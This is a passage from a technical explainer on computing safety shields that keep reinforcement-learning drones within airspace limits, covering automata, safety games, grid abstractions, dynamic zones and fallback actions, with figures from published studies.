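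The automaton's grace period doesn't create a legal one, so someone has to guarantee advance notice of closures. If the authority closes the airspace with immediate effect, a drone that leaves within 24 seconds has still been in closed airspace for up to 24 seconds. Traffic management systems might be able to provide that guarantee. NASA worked through a case in which a dynamic restriction disrupts the planned volumes of a rail-inspection flight, which then receives updated ones. In a pilot programme described in the FAA's *UPP Technical Summary Report*, private service suppliers generated volume reservations and shared information about operators' plans. A shield designer would want such a system to guarantee a minimum time between the announcement of a reservation and its start.

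If the actual notice is shorter than the automaton assumes, the shield's guarantee no longer applies. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a general remedy for broken assumptions, in which a program detects the violation during operation, repairs the formulas and computes a new shield from them. Repairing airspace rules this way needs care, because a repair that makes a rule easier to keep might also make it differ from the law. It is safer to relax the task goals instead, as the planner in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation* may do when they become infeasible.

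### Switching between sets of zones

A designer who knows in advance which zones might activate could compute a shield for every combination of active zones and switch between them in flight. Ten zones have 1,024 combinations, which may be manageable, but 30 have over a billion. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) instead compute one shield per zone and combine the relevant ones during operation. The combined shield first allows only the actions that every individual shield allows.

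That step alone can leave the drone with no safe action. Suppose a drone flies into a narrowing gap between two zones. Each zone's shield allows this because the drone can still turn away from that zone, but at the end of the gap the two shields have no action in common. The method therefore also removes such dead ends, and then the states that lead to them, until every remaining state has a safe action.

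Corsi and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground robot with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The shield could detect obstacles only within a small square around the robot. Preparing the individual shields took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how finely the model divided the space. Across 70 random navigation problems, combining them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. But each simulated step represented only 0.1 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 20 metres during a two-second computation, so the notice period has to include the computing time.

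The switch can also fail, because the new shield may have no safe action for the robot's current state. The old shield then stays active until the new one can take over. This works for the robot because the old shield treats everything beyond the visible square as an obstacle, and the obstacles don't move. It would not work for a zone that activates around a drone, because the old shield would let the drone stay there, so the grace-period rule has to be in the automaton before take-off.

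### Six rules on a mission map

The most detailed application of these ideas to drones is *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019), first presented at a conference in 2016. A human operator, rather than a learned policy, gives high-level commands, such as monitoring a location, and a planner turns them into a sequence of waypoints. The shield sits between the planner and the autopilot and can replace a waypoint before the autopilot receives it.

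The map has 15 waypoints, three tall buildings, a restricted operating zone, the path of a possible adversary, two ground sensors that report targets, and a region with reliable radio communication. The shield enforces six rules:

| Rule | What the automaton has to store |
|---|---|
| 1. Fly only between directly connected waypoints | Current waypoint |
| 2. Do not stay where communication is unreliable | Current waypoint |
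| 3. Leave the restricted zone within 2 steps | Steps spent in the zone |
| 4. Visit the adversary's path at most once in any 3 steps | Time since the last visit |
| 5. Visit a given waypoint within 7 steps of a sensor's report | A countdown for each sensor |
| 6. Reach the landing site within 10 steps once the battery is low | A countdown |

Only the third rule is an airspace limit in the ordinary sense, and the map has no altitudes. Still, the rules cover most kinds of memory that airspace limits require.

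The automaton for rule 1 has 16 states, one for each waypoint and one for the error. Adding rule 2 keeps the number at 16, because the current waypoint already shows whether the drone has stayed put. Adding rule 3 raises it to 19, as expected if three waypoints lie in the restricted zone, since each needs two states, one for the first step in the zone and one for the second.

### When the planner loses track of the drone

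A shield that corrects a command can also leave the drone somewhere other than where the planner assumes it is. The original shields of Bloem and colleagues were "k-stabilizing", meaning that after a wrong output from the design, the shield could deviate from the design's outputs for at most k consecutive steps before it had to pass them through again. Humphrey and colleagues found that no shield on their map could guarantee this for any k.

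In their example, the drone starts at waypoint 3. The operator asks it to monitor waypoint 12, which is in the restricted zone. The planner sends the drone to waypoint 11 and then to 12, and the shield accepts both moves. The planner next tells the drone to stay at 12. This would break rule 3, so the shield sends it to 15 instead. The planner still assumes the drone is at 12 and sends it to 13. Waypoint 15 has no direct connection to 13, so the shield sends the drone to 14 first. If the operator then asks for 12 again, the shield has to send the drone back to 15. An unlucky series of commands could keep the drone one move behind the planner's assumed position forever, even though it would never break a rule.

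Humphrey and colleagues therefore introduced "admissible" shields. When a shield can guarantee recovery within some number of steps, an admissible shield guarantees it in the fewest possible. Otherwise, it picks the correction that would allow the quickest recovery if the operator and planner happened to cooperate. In the example, the drone is at 14 while the planner assumes it is at 13. If the operator now asks the drone to wait at 13, the shield can move it there, and the two positions agree again. On the 15-waypoint map, recovery with such cooperation took at least 5 to 7 steps, depending on the rules. Admissible shields also cope with further wrong commands during recovery, whereas the original ones stopped limiting their deviations after a second error. Both kinds of shield enforce the safety rules throughout, but they differ in how faithfully they let the drone follow its orders.

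### The cost of more rules

To recover quickly from a forbidden waypoint, the shield has to infer which permitted waypoint the planner intended. The forbidden waypoint alone doesn't identify it, so the shield tracks all the permitted ones and discards possibilities as further commands arrive. Each state of this tracking component is a set of states of the rule automaton. An automaton with n states has 2ⁿ such sets, so the worst-case time to compute an admissible shield is exponential in the size of the automaton.

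The table below gives the computing times on the 15-waypoint map. The last column comes from the 2017 paper by Bloem and colleagues, which used the same map for preemptive shields. These shields give the operator a list of safe waypoints to choose from.

| Rules | Automaton states | Admissible shield | Preemptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 s | 0.01 s |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 | 19 s | 0.27 s |
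| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 23 | 28 s | 0.92 s |
| 1, 5 (first sensor) | 84 | 173 s | 0.9 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 (first sensor) | 100 | 307 s | 12.48 s |
| 1, 6 | 115 | 690 s | 1.6 s |

The admissible shields took far less time to compute than expected from the worst case. Going from 16 to 115 states multiplies the number of possible sets of states by about 10³⁰, but the computation time rose less than sixtyfold. The time also depends on the size of the map. With 31 waypoints, rules 1 to 4 gave an automaton of only 38 states, but the computation took 238 seconds.

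Neither paper reports a time for all six rules together. Rule 5 needs two 7-step countdowns and rule 6 needs one 10-step countdown, so with 15 waypoints the product could have up to 15 × 8 × 8 × 11, or 10,560, states before rules 3 and 4 add any. Many of these would be unreachable or redundant, but the tested cases are little help in estimating the time at that size.

Deadlines add the most states to the automaton, so the zone that activates in flight is a problem. Its grace period of 48 steps is nearly five times as long as the longest deadline on the map. The designer could count it in ticks of four seconds, which would replace 48 counts with 6. But the zone may activate just before a tick ends, so the automaton has to treat that tick as already used. This would leave the drone 20 of its 24 seconds and reduce how far it could go into the zone from 200 metres to 160.

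The preemptive shields took much less time to compute, partly because they ran on a faster computer but mainly because they act before the operator chooses. This leaves no wrong command to interpret, so the shields don't need to track sets of possibilities. In a flight simulator, a drone that had spent two steps in the restricted zone had four neighbouring waypoints to choose from, and the shield removed the two inside the zone.

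A learned policy may not need the recovery machinery either. The planner fell behind because it kept computing from a position the drone had never reached. A policy that reads the drone's actual position at every step chooses its next action from wherever the shield has put the drone. But a policy that commits to a route several waypoints ahead could have the same problem as the planner.

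## Computing the shield from a model of the drone

A safety automaton does not describe how a drone moves, so it cannot show whether a drone climbing past 116 metres still has room to level off below a 120-metre ceiling. To find out, the designer builds a finite model of the drone, combines it with the automaton and works backwards from the error states to identify every state in which a violation has become unavoidable. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to one of these states. If the limits are known in advance, the designer can do this calculation before take-off. In flight, the shield only has to look up the drone's current state in a table of permitted actions.

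### From continuous motion to a finite model

A drone's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the designer divides each quantity into intervals to get a finite model, or abstraction. A cell combines one interval from each quantity, such as "between 114 and 116 metres high and climbing at 1 to 3 metres per second". In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) use a cautious rule to connect the cells. The model includes a move from one cell to another under an action if at least one state in the first cell could end up in the second after one step of that action.

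A drone flying east at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in a half-second step. If cells are 10 metres wide, a drone that starts between 0 and 10 metres ends up between 7.5 and 17.5 metres, so the model must include both staying in the first cell and moving to the second. Because the model allows the drone to stay at every step, it also allows the drone to fly east for a minute without leaving the first cell, which is impossible at that speed. This extra behaviour makes the shield more cautious but not less safe, because the real drone's behaviour is still among the cases the shield has to handle. Wind adds more cells where the drone might end up.

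The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule. In the water-tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the policy must learn to save energy while running a heater whose consumption nobody knows in advance, but the shield's model contains only the water level and the possible rates of flow. For their simulated car, the shield's only input is which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. A model of a drone could leave out the camera image and the delivery address.

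Package weight is harder to leave out because a heavy drone brakes more slowly. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), who present a tool for computing shields automatically in *Uppaal Coshy*, warn that omitting the wrong variable can make a shield unsound. Their rule of thumb is to omit a variable only if it has the same value at every decision or affects only performance. A designer could add the weight to the model or assume the heaviest package on every flight.

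The designer also has to decide whether leaving the modelled range counts as safe or unsafe, and Uppaal Coshy supports either choice. For a drone, flying off the map should count as unsafe, since nobody has checked which limits apply there.

### The game between the shield and the environment

The designer next forms the product of the model and the safety automaton, in which each state pairs a cell with an automaton state. A plain ceiling adds almost no states, because its automaton has only one working state and one error state. If the drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps, each cell inside the zone appears twice. For the water tank, the product has 602 states after all the error states are merged into one.

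The shield and the environment then play a safety game on the product. At each step the shield picks an action, and the environment picks one of the outcomes that the model allows. The shield wins if the game never reaches an error state. The model needs no probabilities because a gust that occurs once a year counts as much as one that occurs every minute.

To find the states from which the shield can win, a program starts with all the states that are not errors. It removes every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome outside the remaining set. These removals may leave other states without a safe action, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. The states that remain form the winning region W, which is the largest set satisfying

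W = Safe ∩ {s : ∃a ∀s′ (s –a→ s′ ⇒ s′ ∈ W)}

Here Safe is the set of states that are not errors, and s –a→ s′ means that action a can lead from s to s′. A state belongs to W if it is not an error and some action (∃a) keeps the drone in W whatever the outcome (∀s′). W is defined as the largest such set because the empty set also satisfies the equation. The calculation always ends because the number of states is finite and a removed state is never added back.

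The shield then allows these actions in each state s of W:

Allowed(s) = {a : ∀s′ (s –a→ s′ ⇒ s′ ∈ W)}

Every state in W has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the drone in W. The drone can therefore go on forever without reaching an error, whichever allowed actions the policy chooses.

### A drone climbing towards its ceiling in calm air

In a small example that leaves out the floor, the ceiling is 120 metres and the shield acts once a second. The drone's vertical speed v is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 metres per second. Each action changes v by −2, 0 or +2 without leaving that range, and the height then changes by the new v. In calm air every action has exactly one outcome, so the environment has only one possible move.

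The program starts with all states at or below 120 metres. At v = 4, the hardest braking only reduces the speed to 2, so the drone rises another 2 metres. The first round therefore removes all states with v = 4 above 118 metres. At every other speed the drone can stop rising immediately, so those states stay.

The second round checks whether these removals trapped any other state. A drone at 116 metres with v = 2 could reach a removed state by speeding up, but it could also hold its speed or slow down, so its state is kept. No other state is trapped, so the calculation ends. The greatest safe height is 118 metres at v = 4 and 120 metres at every other speed.

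The table gives the greatest height at which the shield allows each action:

| Current v | Reduce v by 2 | Hold v | Increase v by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 118 m | 114 m | Not available |
| 2 m/s | 120 m | 118 m | 114 m |
| 0 m/s | 120 m | 120 m | 118 m |
| −2 m/s | 120 m | 120 m | 120 m |
| −4 m/s | Not available | 120 m | 120 m |

At 116 metres and v = 2, the shield forbids speeding up. The drone would reach 120 metres with v = 4, which is within the limit, but a second later it would be at 122 metres or higher. A program that checked only the next height would allow the action. Holding speed takes the drone to 118 metres with v = 2, where it can still level off, so the shield allows that. At 114 metres and v = 2, the shield allows both actions. If the drone speeds up there, it reaches 118 metres with v = 4, slows to v = 2 as it rises to 120 metres, and then levels off.

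The shield allows every action at or below 114 metres, so the designer can merge all those heights into one cell. This leaves four height cells and 20 states. A model with a separate cell for every 2 metres from the ground up would have 305 states. In moving air, one action could lead to several heights, so the shield would have to intervene at lower heights.

### Necessary interventions and acceptable risk

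Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield computed this way blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action would create a risk that no later action could remove. The real environment may not be that one, so if a designer assumes weaker braking than the drone has, the shield will still block harmless actions.

The guarantee also requires the drone to start inside the winning region, in which case the rule is called realizable. In the ceiling example, a drone that starts at 120 metres with v = 4 will break the rule whatever the shield does. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this idea to models whose probabilities are uncertain. Its shields are realizable if, after any permitted sequence of actions, the policy can continue in a way that complies with the rule for every set of probabilities the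 model allows.

Some shields accept a small risk instead of guarding against every outcome. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of each action in each state and blocks actions according to a threshold the user sets. In a grid world where the agent could slip into lava, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 prevented all but a few accidents. With the threshold at zero, the tool computes a worst-case shield, as in the ceiling example. An operator who wants to claim that a drone cannot leave its permitted airspace needs the worst-case shield, even though it may keep the drone further from the boundary.

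### How coarse cells lower the usable ceiling

In the ceiling example, cells 2 metres high work perfectly because every move shifts one whole cell onto another. Larger cells do not line up with the moves. If the top cell covers heights from just above 110 metres to 120, the model treats a drone at 111 metres the same as one at 119. A 2-metre climb from that cell could end at 121 metres, so the shield forbids climbing anywhere in the cell.

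The same calculation gives these results for three cell heights:

| Height of each cell | Climbing at 2 m/s allowed from | Climbing at 4 m/s allowed from | Greatest height the drone can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 118 m or lower | 114 m or lower | 120 m |
| 4 m | 116 m or lower | 112 m or lower | 118 m |
| 10 m | 110 m or lower | 100 m or lower | 112 m |

The drone itself is the same in every row, but the 10-metre grid costs it 8 metres of legal airspace.

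A coarse grid can even leave the winning region empty. The 2024 paper by Brorholt and colleagues gives the example of an object that circles a round obstacle and never touches it. On a coarse square grid, each cell near the obstacle contains points from which the object moves into a cell that overlaps the obstacle, so the program removes these nearby cells. It then removes their neighbours for the same reason, and continues until no cell is left. An empty winning region therefore doesn't prove that the rule is impossible to keep, because a finer grid may be enough to fix the problem.

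### The number of states for a three-dimensional drone

Finer grids quickly become expensive because the numbers of intervals multiply. A drone that moves in three dimensions has three position coordinates and three velocities. For a volume one kilometre square and 120 metres high, a fairly coarse model might have:

| Quantity | Intervals or values |
|---|---|
| East–west position, in 10 m cells | 100 |
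| North–south position, in 10 m cells | 100 |
| Height, in 2 m cells | 60 |
| East–west speed, from −15 to 15 m/s in steps of 5 | 7 |
| North–south speed, likewise | 7 |
| Vertical speed | 5 |

Multiplying these gives 147 million states, before the designer adds tilt, battery charge or any memory for the rules. Halving every interval would multiply the total by about 2⁶, or 64, to more than 9 billion. A zone with a grace period of 48 steps would also need about 48 copies of every state inside it.

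Published timings suggest how long such a calculation might take. Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for two grid worlds, the car and the water tank in about two seconds or less each, but those models were tiny. Brorholt and colleagues used Uppaal Coshy to compute a shield for a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion, which took 218 seconds for a model with 1.43 million cells. In each cell, the tool simulated both of the player's actions from nine sample points, three along each of the two continuous dimensions. The drone model has six dimensions, so the same density would require 3⁶, or 729, sample points per cell, and three choices on each axis would give 27 actions. At the same number of simulations per second, the drone's shield would take roughly nine months to compute.

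With many dimensions, the computation can finish and still give no useful guarantee. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), which compares software for verifying systems with random behaviour, includes a seven-dimensional car model whose state space was divided into only 5 to 7 cells along each dimension. Building the abstraction of 157,500 states took over five hours, and computing the controller took about another 25 hours. The car had to reach a target set, but no cell lay entirely inside that set, so the guaranteed probability of success was zero. This task was harder than avoiding an error, but a keep-in fence would cause the same problem if the permitted volume were narrower than a cell.

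### Making the calculation smaller

For simple airspace, the designer can compute one shield for the ceiling and another for a vertical fence. The ceiling shield depends only on height and vertical speed, which gives 60 × 5 = 300 states, and the fence shield depends only on horizontal position and speed, which gives 490,000. Together they need about 490,300 states, compared with 147 million for a single combined shield.

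The split works only if the two kinds of motion don't interfere. A quadrotor brakes sideways by tilting, which leaves less of its thrust to control height, so both models have to use braking rates that the drone can achieve at the same time. A no-fly zone with its top at 60 metres also links the two, because the drone's height determines whether it may be at a given horizontal position. The designer could avoid this by extending the zone up to the ceiling, but the drone then couldn't fly over it.

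Changing the coordinates can also reduce the number of cells. Brorholt and colleagues first described the bouncing ball by its position and velocity, which required 520,000 cells and 19 minutes of computation. When they replaced position with mechanical energy, they needed only 650 cells and 1.3 seconds. A ball's energy stays constant between bounces, so its path runs along the grid instead of cutting across it. When they used energy and position without velocity, every cell became unsafe, because a ball with a given energy and position could be either rising or falling.

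A similar change might suit a drone near its ceiling. The ball's energy divided by its weight is p + v²/(2g), where p is its height, v is its speed and g is gravity. This is the height at which a rising ball would stop. For a drone at height h that can slow its climb at a rate a, the corresponding quantity is h + v²/(2a), the peak it would reach if it braked immediately. The limit on this peak is the same at every climbing speed, so a coarse grid could represent it well. Brorholt and colleagues tested their method on a simplified satellite, the ball and a pole balanced on a cart, so its benefit for drones is unproven.

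Storing a finished shield can take much less memory than computing it. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so Uppaal Coshy's companion program merges them into larger regions. It reduced the ball's 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions in 53 seconds. This would make a shield easier to fit on a drone's flight computer, but it doesn't shorten the original calculation.

### Simulated transitions weaken the proof

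Much of the computing time goes into finding which cells can follow which. For the bouncing ball, a method guaranteed to find every transition took 41 hours, while one based on simulation took 19 minutes. Uppaal Coshy uses simulation, so it can miss a rare outcome or one that begins between two sample points. If the missed outcome leads to an error, the shield may allow an unsafe action.

In the ceiling example, a designer could safely sample only the highest point of each cell, because a drone that starts higher also ends higher. No starting point is obviously the worst for a drone turning near the corner of a no-fly zone.

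Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested their shields statistically. None of 10,000 simulated two-minute runs with the ball failed, so the failure rate is below 0.053% with 99% confidence. This is good evidence, but it allows for a failure rate of up to about one in 1,900 runs, while a shield computed from a complete set of transitions would rule out failure under its model.

### Zones known only at run time

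A shield can sometimes handle a limit that changes in flight without a new calculation. If it uses distance below the ceiling instead of height, the same table works for ceilings of 100 and 120 metres. But if the ceiling drops to 100 metres while the drone in the example is at 118 metres and climbing at 4 metres per second, the drone needs 8 seconds to get below it, even with the hardest braking and the fastest descent. The rule therefore needs a grace period at least that long.

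Zones that can appear in any arrangement are harder to handle. Corsi and colleagues designed dynamic shields for "parametric" specifications, in which any selection from a known list of limits may apply. These dynamic shields combine one precomputed shield per zone. On the coarsest grid in their robot experiment, the visible area has 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. The method needs 400 shields, whereas preparing one for every arrangement would take 2⁴⁰⁰.

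Corsi and colleagues prove that, once the program has removed the dead ends, the combined shield allows exactly what a shield calculated from scratch for the same zones would allow. Combining shields is also faster than starting from scratch, because each round of the backward calculation takes time in proportion to the number of moves in the model, and the individual shields have already ruled out many of them.

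The preparation times on a personal computer were as follows, with distances in the units of the simulation, where the visible area is 2 units wide:

| Cell width | Heading interval | Building the model | Computing the individual shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 radians | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08 | 0.25 radians | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06 | 0.20 radians | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

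During operation, the advantage over a full recalculation grew as the grid became finer.

The robot's model had only three dimensions, two for position and one for heading. Adding the 60 heights and 5 vertical speeds from the drone model would multiply the number of cells by 300. If the computing time grew in proportion, a one-second update would take five minutes, far too long for a zone that activates in flight. A drone would probably need a two-dimensional version that treats each zone as reaching from the ground to the ceiling. In the simulations, the robot also sometimes got stuck, though it stayed safe.

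### Explaining why a shield cannot exist

If the winning region is empty, the designer needs to know whether the grid, the rule or the assumed environment is the cause. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for searching for a short sequence of events that breaks the rule. The method uses real numbers instead of grid cells, so a coarse grid cannot cause a false alarm.

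The example is a simulated drone in a square 21 units wide. The drone must reach a goal while avoiding four circular unsafe zones, each with a radius of 3.5 units, and it may be inside a zone for at most one of any five consecutive steps. It can move itself up to 0.5 units per step along each axis, but the wind can push it up to 0.6. A drone flying at full power against the strongest wind therefore drifts 0.1 units per step, so if it starts one unit directly upwind of a zone, it reaches the edge in ten steps.

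The method looks for two kinds of explanation. An "unconditional" explanation is a fixed series of gusts that breaks the rule whatever the drone does. For gusts w and drone actions a over k steps, a solver checks the statement

∃w₁ … wₖ ∀a₁ … aₖ: the rule fails within k steps

In a "conditional" explanation, each gust may depend on what the drone has done so far, so the order of quantifiers becomes ∃w₁ ∀a₁ ∃w₂ ∀a₂ and so on. In Rodríguez and colleagues' example, the drone recovers from one gust and then a stronger one pushes it the opposite way into a zone.

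These explanations suggest different repairs. The unconditional one shows that the assumed wind is too strong for the drone. If gusts were limited to 0.5, the drone could cancel each one, because its observations include the current gust, and a shield would exist for any start outside the zones. The conditional explanation shows that the model lets the wind reverse from one step to the next, which the designer might reasonably rule out. But either repair only makes the shield computable. If the real wind can still reach 0.6, the operator needs a more powerful drone or calmer weather.

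The simulated drone is also much simpler than a real one. Its actions move it directly, so it never has to brake. If the model included momentum, there would be more ways for wind to force a violation.

Conditional explanations take much longer to find than unconditional ones. Rodríguez and colleagues timed their method on eight industrial specifications, each in two versions. Searching 100 steps ahead for an unconditional explanation took about 20 seconds at most. With the faster of two techniques, the conditional search took about 6 to 90 minutes to look just 10 steps ahead, and it often failed to finish at 20 steps. A designer would therefore try the unconditional search first. If it finds nothing, a shield may still be impossible, because some rules can only be broken by an environment that reacts to the drone.

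### Shields without a given model

All of these methods need an existing model or simulator. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) instead builds a model while the policy trains. A program records which actions led to which results, merges situations that appear to behave alike, and regularly computes a new shield from the resulting model. Merging lets the shield block an action that has gone wrong in a similar situation, even if it has never gone wrong in the current one.

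The shield treats any action it has no record of as safe, because otherwise the policy could never explore. The guarantee therefore holds only once the learned model includes all the relevant behaviour of the real system. In a car-racing simulation, the method reduced training episodes in which the car spun off the road by about 77%. In a small grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, episodes with a collision or other unwanted event fell only from about 6,996 to 5,623. After training, the controllers trained with the shield in the grid world completed 73% of test episodes without such an event, compared with 80% for those trained without it.

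For a drone learning outdoors, each of those training failures could be a real breach. A designer could let the drone fail in a simulator instead, but a tool such as Uppaal Coshy could use that simulator to compute the shield before training begins.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. The policy begins with a small shielded region that the designer already trusts. A program uses the collected data to propose a larger region and accepts it only if it passes a test on separate data. The guarantee is still probabilistic, because the data might be unrepresentative, but the policy does not have to break the rule to learn where the danger is. For a drone, the first region could be a small volume in the middle of the permitted airspace, where the existing autopilot can already hold position.

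## Connecting the shield to the learned policy and the autopilot

A finished shield is a table of permitted actions, and the designer still has to decide where in the drone's control system to use it. The shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action, and it can check waypoints, velocities or airframe tilt. When it rejects an action, the drone needs another one, and stopping is not always safe.

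### Acting before or after the policy's choice

At the start of each time step, a preemptive shield looks up the drone's state and sends the policy a list of safe actions. The policy picks one and the autopilot carries it out. The shield records the choice so it can work out its own next state. If the policy has only a few possible actions, the designer can connect the shield to the last stage of the neural network, where each action gets a score and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Setting a forbidden action's score to minus infinity gives it a probability of zero.

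A post-posed shield looks up each action the policy proposes, passes it on if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. The policy doesn't need any information about the shield, so a designer can add a shield to a finished policy, even if the policy comes from a supplier who won't reveal how it works.

Post-posed shields also suit policies that output continuous quantities such as velocity or thrust, because checking one proposed action is easier than describing every safe one. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* that the set of safe continuous actions often has a complicated shape that is hard to compute.

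Any replacement action that keeps the drone in the winning region is equally safe, but some are much better for the mission. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. Kochdumper and colleagues use action projection, which chooses the safe action closest to the proposed one. For example, a policy might propose flying at 9 metres per second along a fence and 12 towards it, when the drone can safely approach at only 4. Projection would slow the approach to 4 and leave the speed along the fence unchanged, whereas a shield that always substitutes hovering would stop the drone.

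### Rewarding a replaced action

If a post-posed shield is active during training, the designer has to decide what reward the learner should assign to an action the shield replaces. Suppose the policy proposes flying north into a no-fly zone, the shield sends the drone east instead, and the drone earns a reward of 3. The learner assigns the 3 to "east". For "north", Alshiekh and colleagues describe assigning either a punishment, such as −1, or the same reward of 3.

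With the second option, north and east look equally good at that spot, so the trained policy may well choose north. The shield changes every such "north" to "east", but without it the drone would fly into the zone. Punishment discourages these choices but doesn't rule them out. With a preemptive shield, the learner never tries the forbidden actions, so it doesn't learn to score them low. The shield therefore has to stay on in flight in all these cases.

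Punishing the policy for actions the shield replaces can also make it worse at its task. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot had to visit two regions without hitting the walls or another robot. It found the best route only when it ranked three actions at a time and was not punished for replaced ones.

Rules that depend on the drone's past states also make learning harder. If a drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps, a policy that observes only the drone's position can't tell the first step inside from the second, so the shield would sometimes allow and sometimes block the same action at the same position. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that learning still converges under a shield, but they assume that the learner can observe the shield's state as well as the drone's.

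### Coverage planners that reject or mask moves

The clearest drone examples of both arrangements come from work on coverage planning, in which a drone must photograph every part of a target area. *UAV Coverage Path Planning under Varying Power Constraints using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2020) simulates a drone that can either move one cell on a grid or land at each step. Its safety controller works like a post-posed shield. The controller rejects moves into no-fly zones and landings outside the landing zone, and the learner receives a penalty for each rejection. A rejected move still uses one unit of the drone's energy budget, because hovering takes energy too.

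The controller did not force the drone to return before its energy ran out. The trained policies landed in time in 98.26% to 99.78% of the tests, depending on the map. The controller in *Multi-UAV Path Planning for Wireless Data Harvesting with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has the same limitation. It replaces rejected actions with hovering and prevents collisions between drones, but it can't plan a path, so only a penalty discourages the drones from exceeding the flight-time limit.

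Both controllers look only one step ahead, which is enough for the no-fly zones because the simulated drones have no momentum and can stop in any cell. One step is too short for managing the battery, because a drone may lose the ability to reach a landing zone several steps before the battery runs out.

Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Recharge*, fixed this with a preemptive method. Before the flight, a program computes d, the number of steps from each cell to the nearest landing zone by a route that avoids the no-fly zones. The landing itself counts as one step. With b steps of battery left, the drone may make a move only if

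d(next cell) ≤ b − 1

With 10 steps of battery left, the simulated drone may enter a cell 9 steps from a completed landing but not one 10 steps away. The combinations of cell and battery level from which the drone can still complete a landing form a winning region. The program can find this region without solving a general safety game because the simulated drone always moves exactly as commanded.

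The study compared this "invariant" mask with weaker ones, training three policies with each:

| Mask | What it forbids | Result during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Two policies stayed on the ground; the third flew out and never returned |
| Valid | Impossible actions, such as moving while landed | No task completed; 10–20% of episodes ended in a crash or other violation |
| Immediate | Also moves into no-fly zones | About 90–95% of tasks completed by the end; the rest ended in a crash |
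| Invariant | Also moves that leave too little battery to land | No violations, and the fastest learning |

The immediate mask checks only the next position, as a plain geofence does. It kept the drone out of every no-fly zone but still let it run out of power. Checking further ahead also made the task easier to learn, because episodes no longer ended early in a crash.

A safe drone can still get stuck. In some flights, the 2023 planner moved the drone back and forth until the mask forced it to return and recharge, then repeated this. Giving the policy a map of its recent positions raised task completion on the training maps from 95.5% to 98.9% when the policy always took its highest-scoring action. A shield that replaces rejected moves with hovering could have the same problem, because the drone stays where it is, the policy receives nearly the same observation, and it proposes the same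 forbidden move again.

### Waypoints, velocities and attitudes

The designer also has to choose which kind of command the shield will check. Lower-level commands change faster and require a more detailed model:

| Command | Typical update rate | What an automaton can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Every few seconds to once a minute | Zones, corridor directions, visits and deadlines |
| Velocity | A few times a second or more | The same, plus speed and stopping distance on a coarse grid |
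| Attitude, body rates or rotor thrust | 50 to several hundred times a second | The rules that apply, but not the motion itself |

A waypoint shield has the smallest model but the least control over the drone's motion between waypoints. It needs a guarantee that the autopilot will stay within some distance of the planned path, and the permitted volume must shrink by that distance. A velocity shield controls the motion more closely, but the drone takes time to reach a new velocity. If it takes 0.3 seconds to respond, a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 metres before it starts to brake, and the model must account for that distance.

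The model becomes too large if the shield works at the level of attitude. The velocity model of a square kilometre of airspace had 147 million states. Adding two tilt angles and three rates of rotation, each divided into ten intervals, would raise this to nearly 15 trillion.

Short time steps also cause problems when the model's cells are coarse. If the shield acts 400 times a second and the drone brakes at 5 metres per second squared, each step reduces the speed by only about 0.01 metres per second. In a model with speed intervals 5 metres per second wide, a drone could brake at every step and never leave its interval. A real drone could not do this, but the safety game has to account for it, so it would rule out flying towards the fence at any distance.

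The shield's computing time matters at every level. Kochdumper and colleagues recommend reserving a fixed time for the calculation, predicting where the vehicle could be when that time ends, and starting the safety check from there. If the calculation overruns, the vehicle continues with its last safe plan or performs an emergency manoeuvre.

### Choosing a fallback action

Many designs use one fixed fallback action, such as hovering, whenever the shield rejects a command. This works only if the fallback is safe in every state where the shield might need it, and each of the usual choices has exceptions:

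| Fallback | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Hold position | The drone must leave its zone by a deadline, its battery is low, or it has fixed wings |
| Brake | The boundary is closer than the stopping distance, or another aircraft is close behind |
| Turn back | The corridor is one-way, or the route home crosses a no-fly zone or climbs above a ceiling |
| Land | The ground below is in a prohibited area or is water, a road or a crowd |

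If a drone in a restricted area has enough battery to reach the edge, leaving is better than landing, because many restrictions begin at the surface. A drone that lands inside the strip along the US–Mexico border, for example, is still in the restricted area, and its operator needs approval to fly it out. The shield can ensure that the drone has enough battery to leave by applying the battery rule from *Learning to Recharge*, with permitted landing sites as the only destinations.

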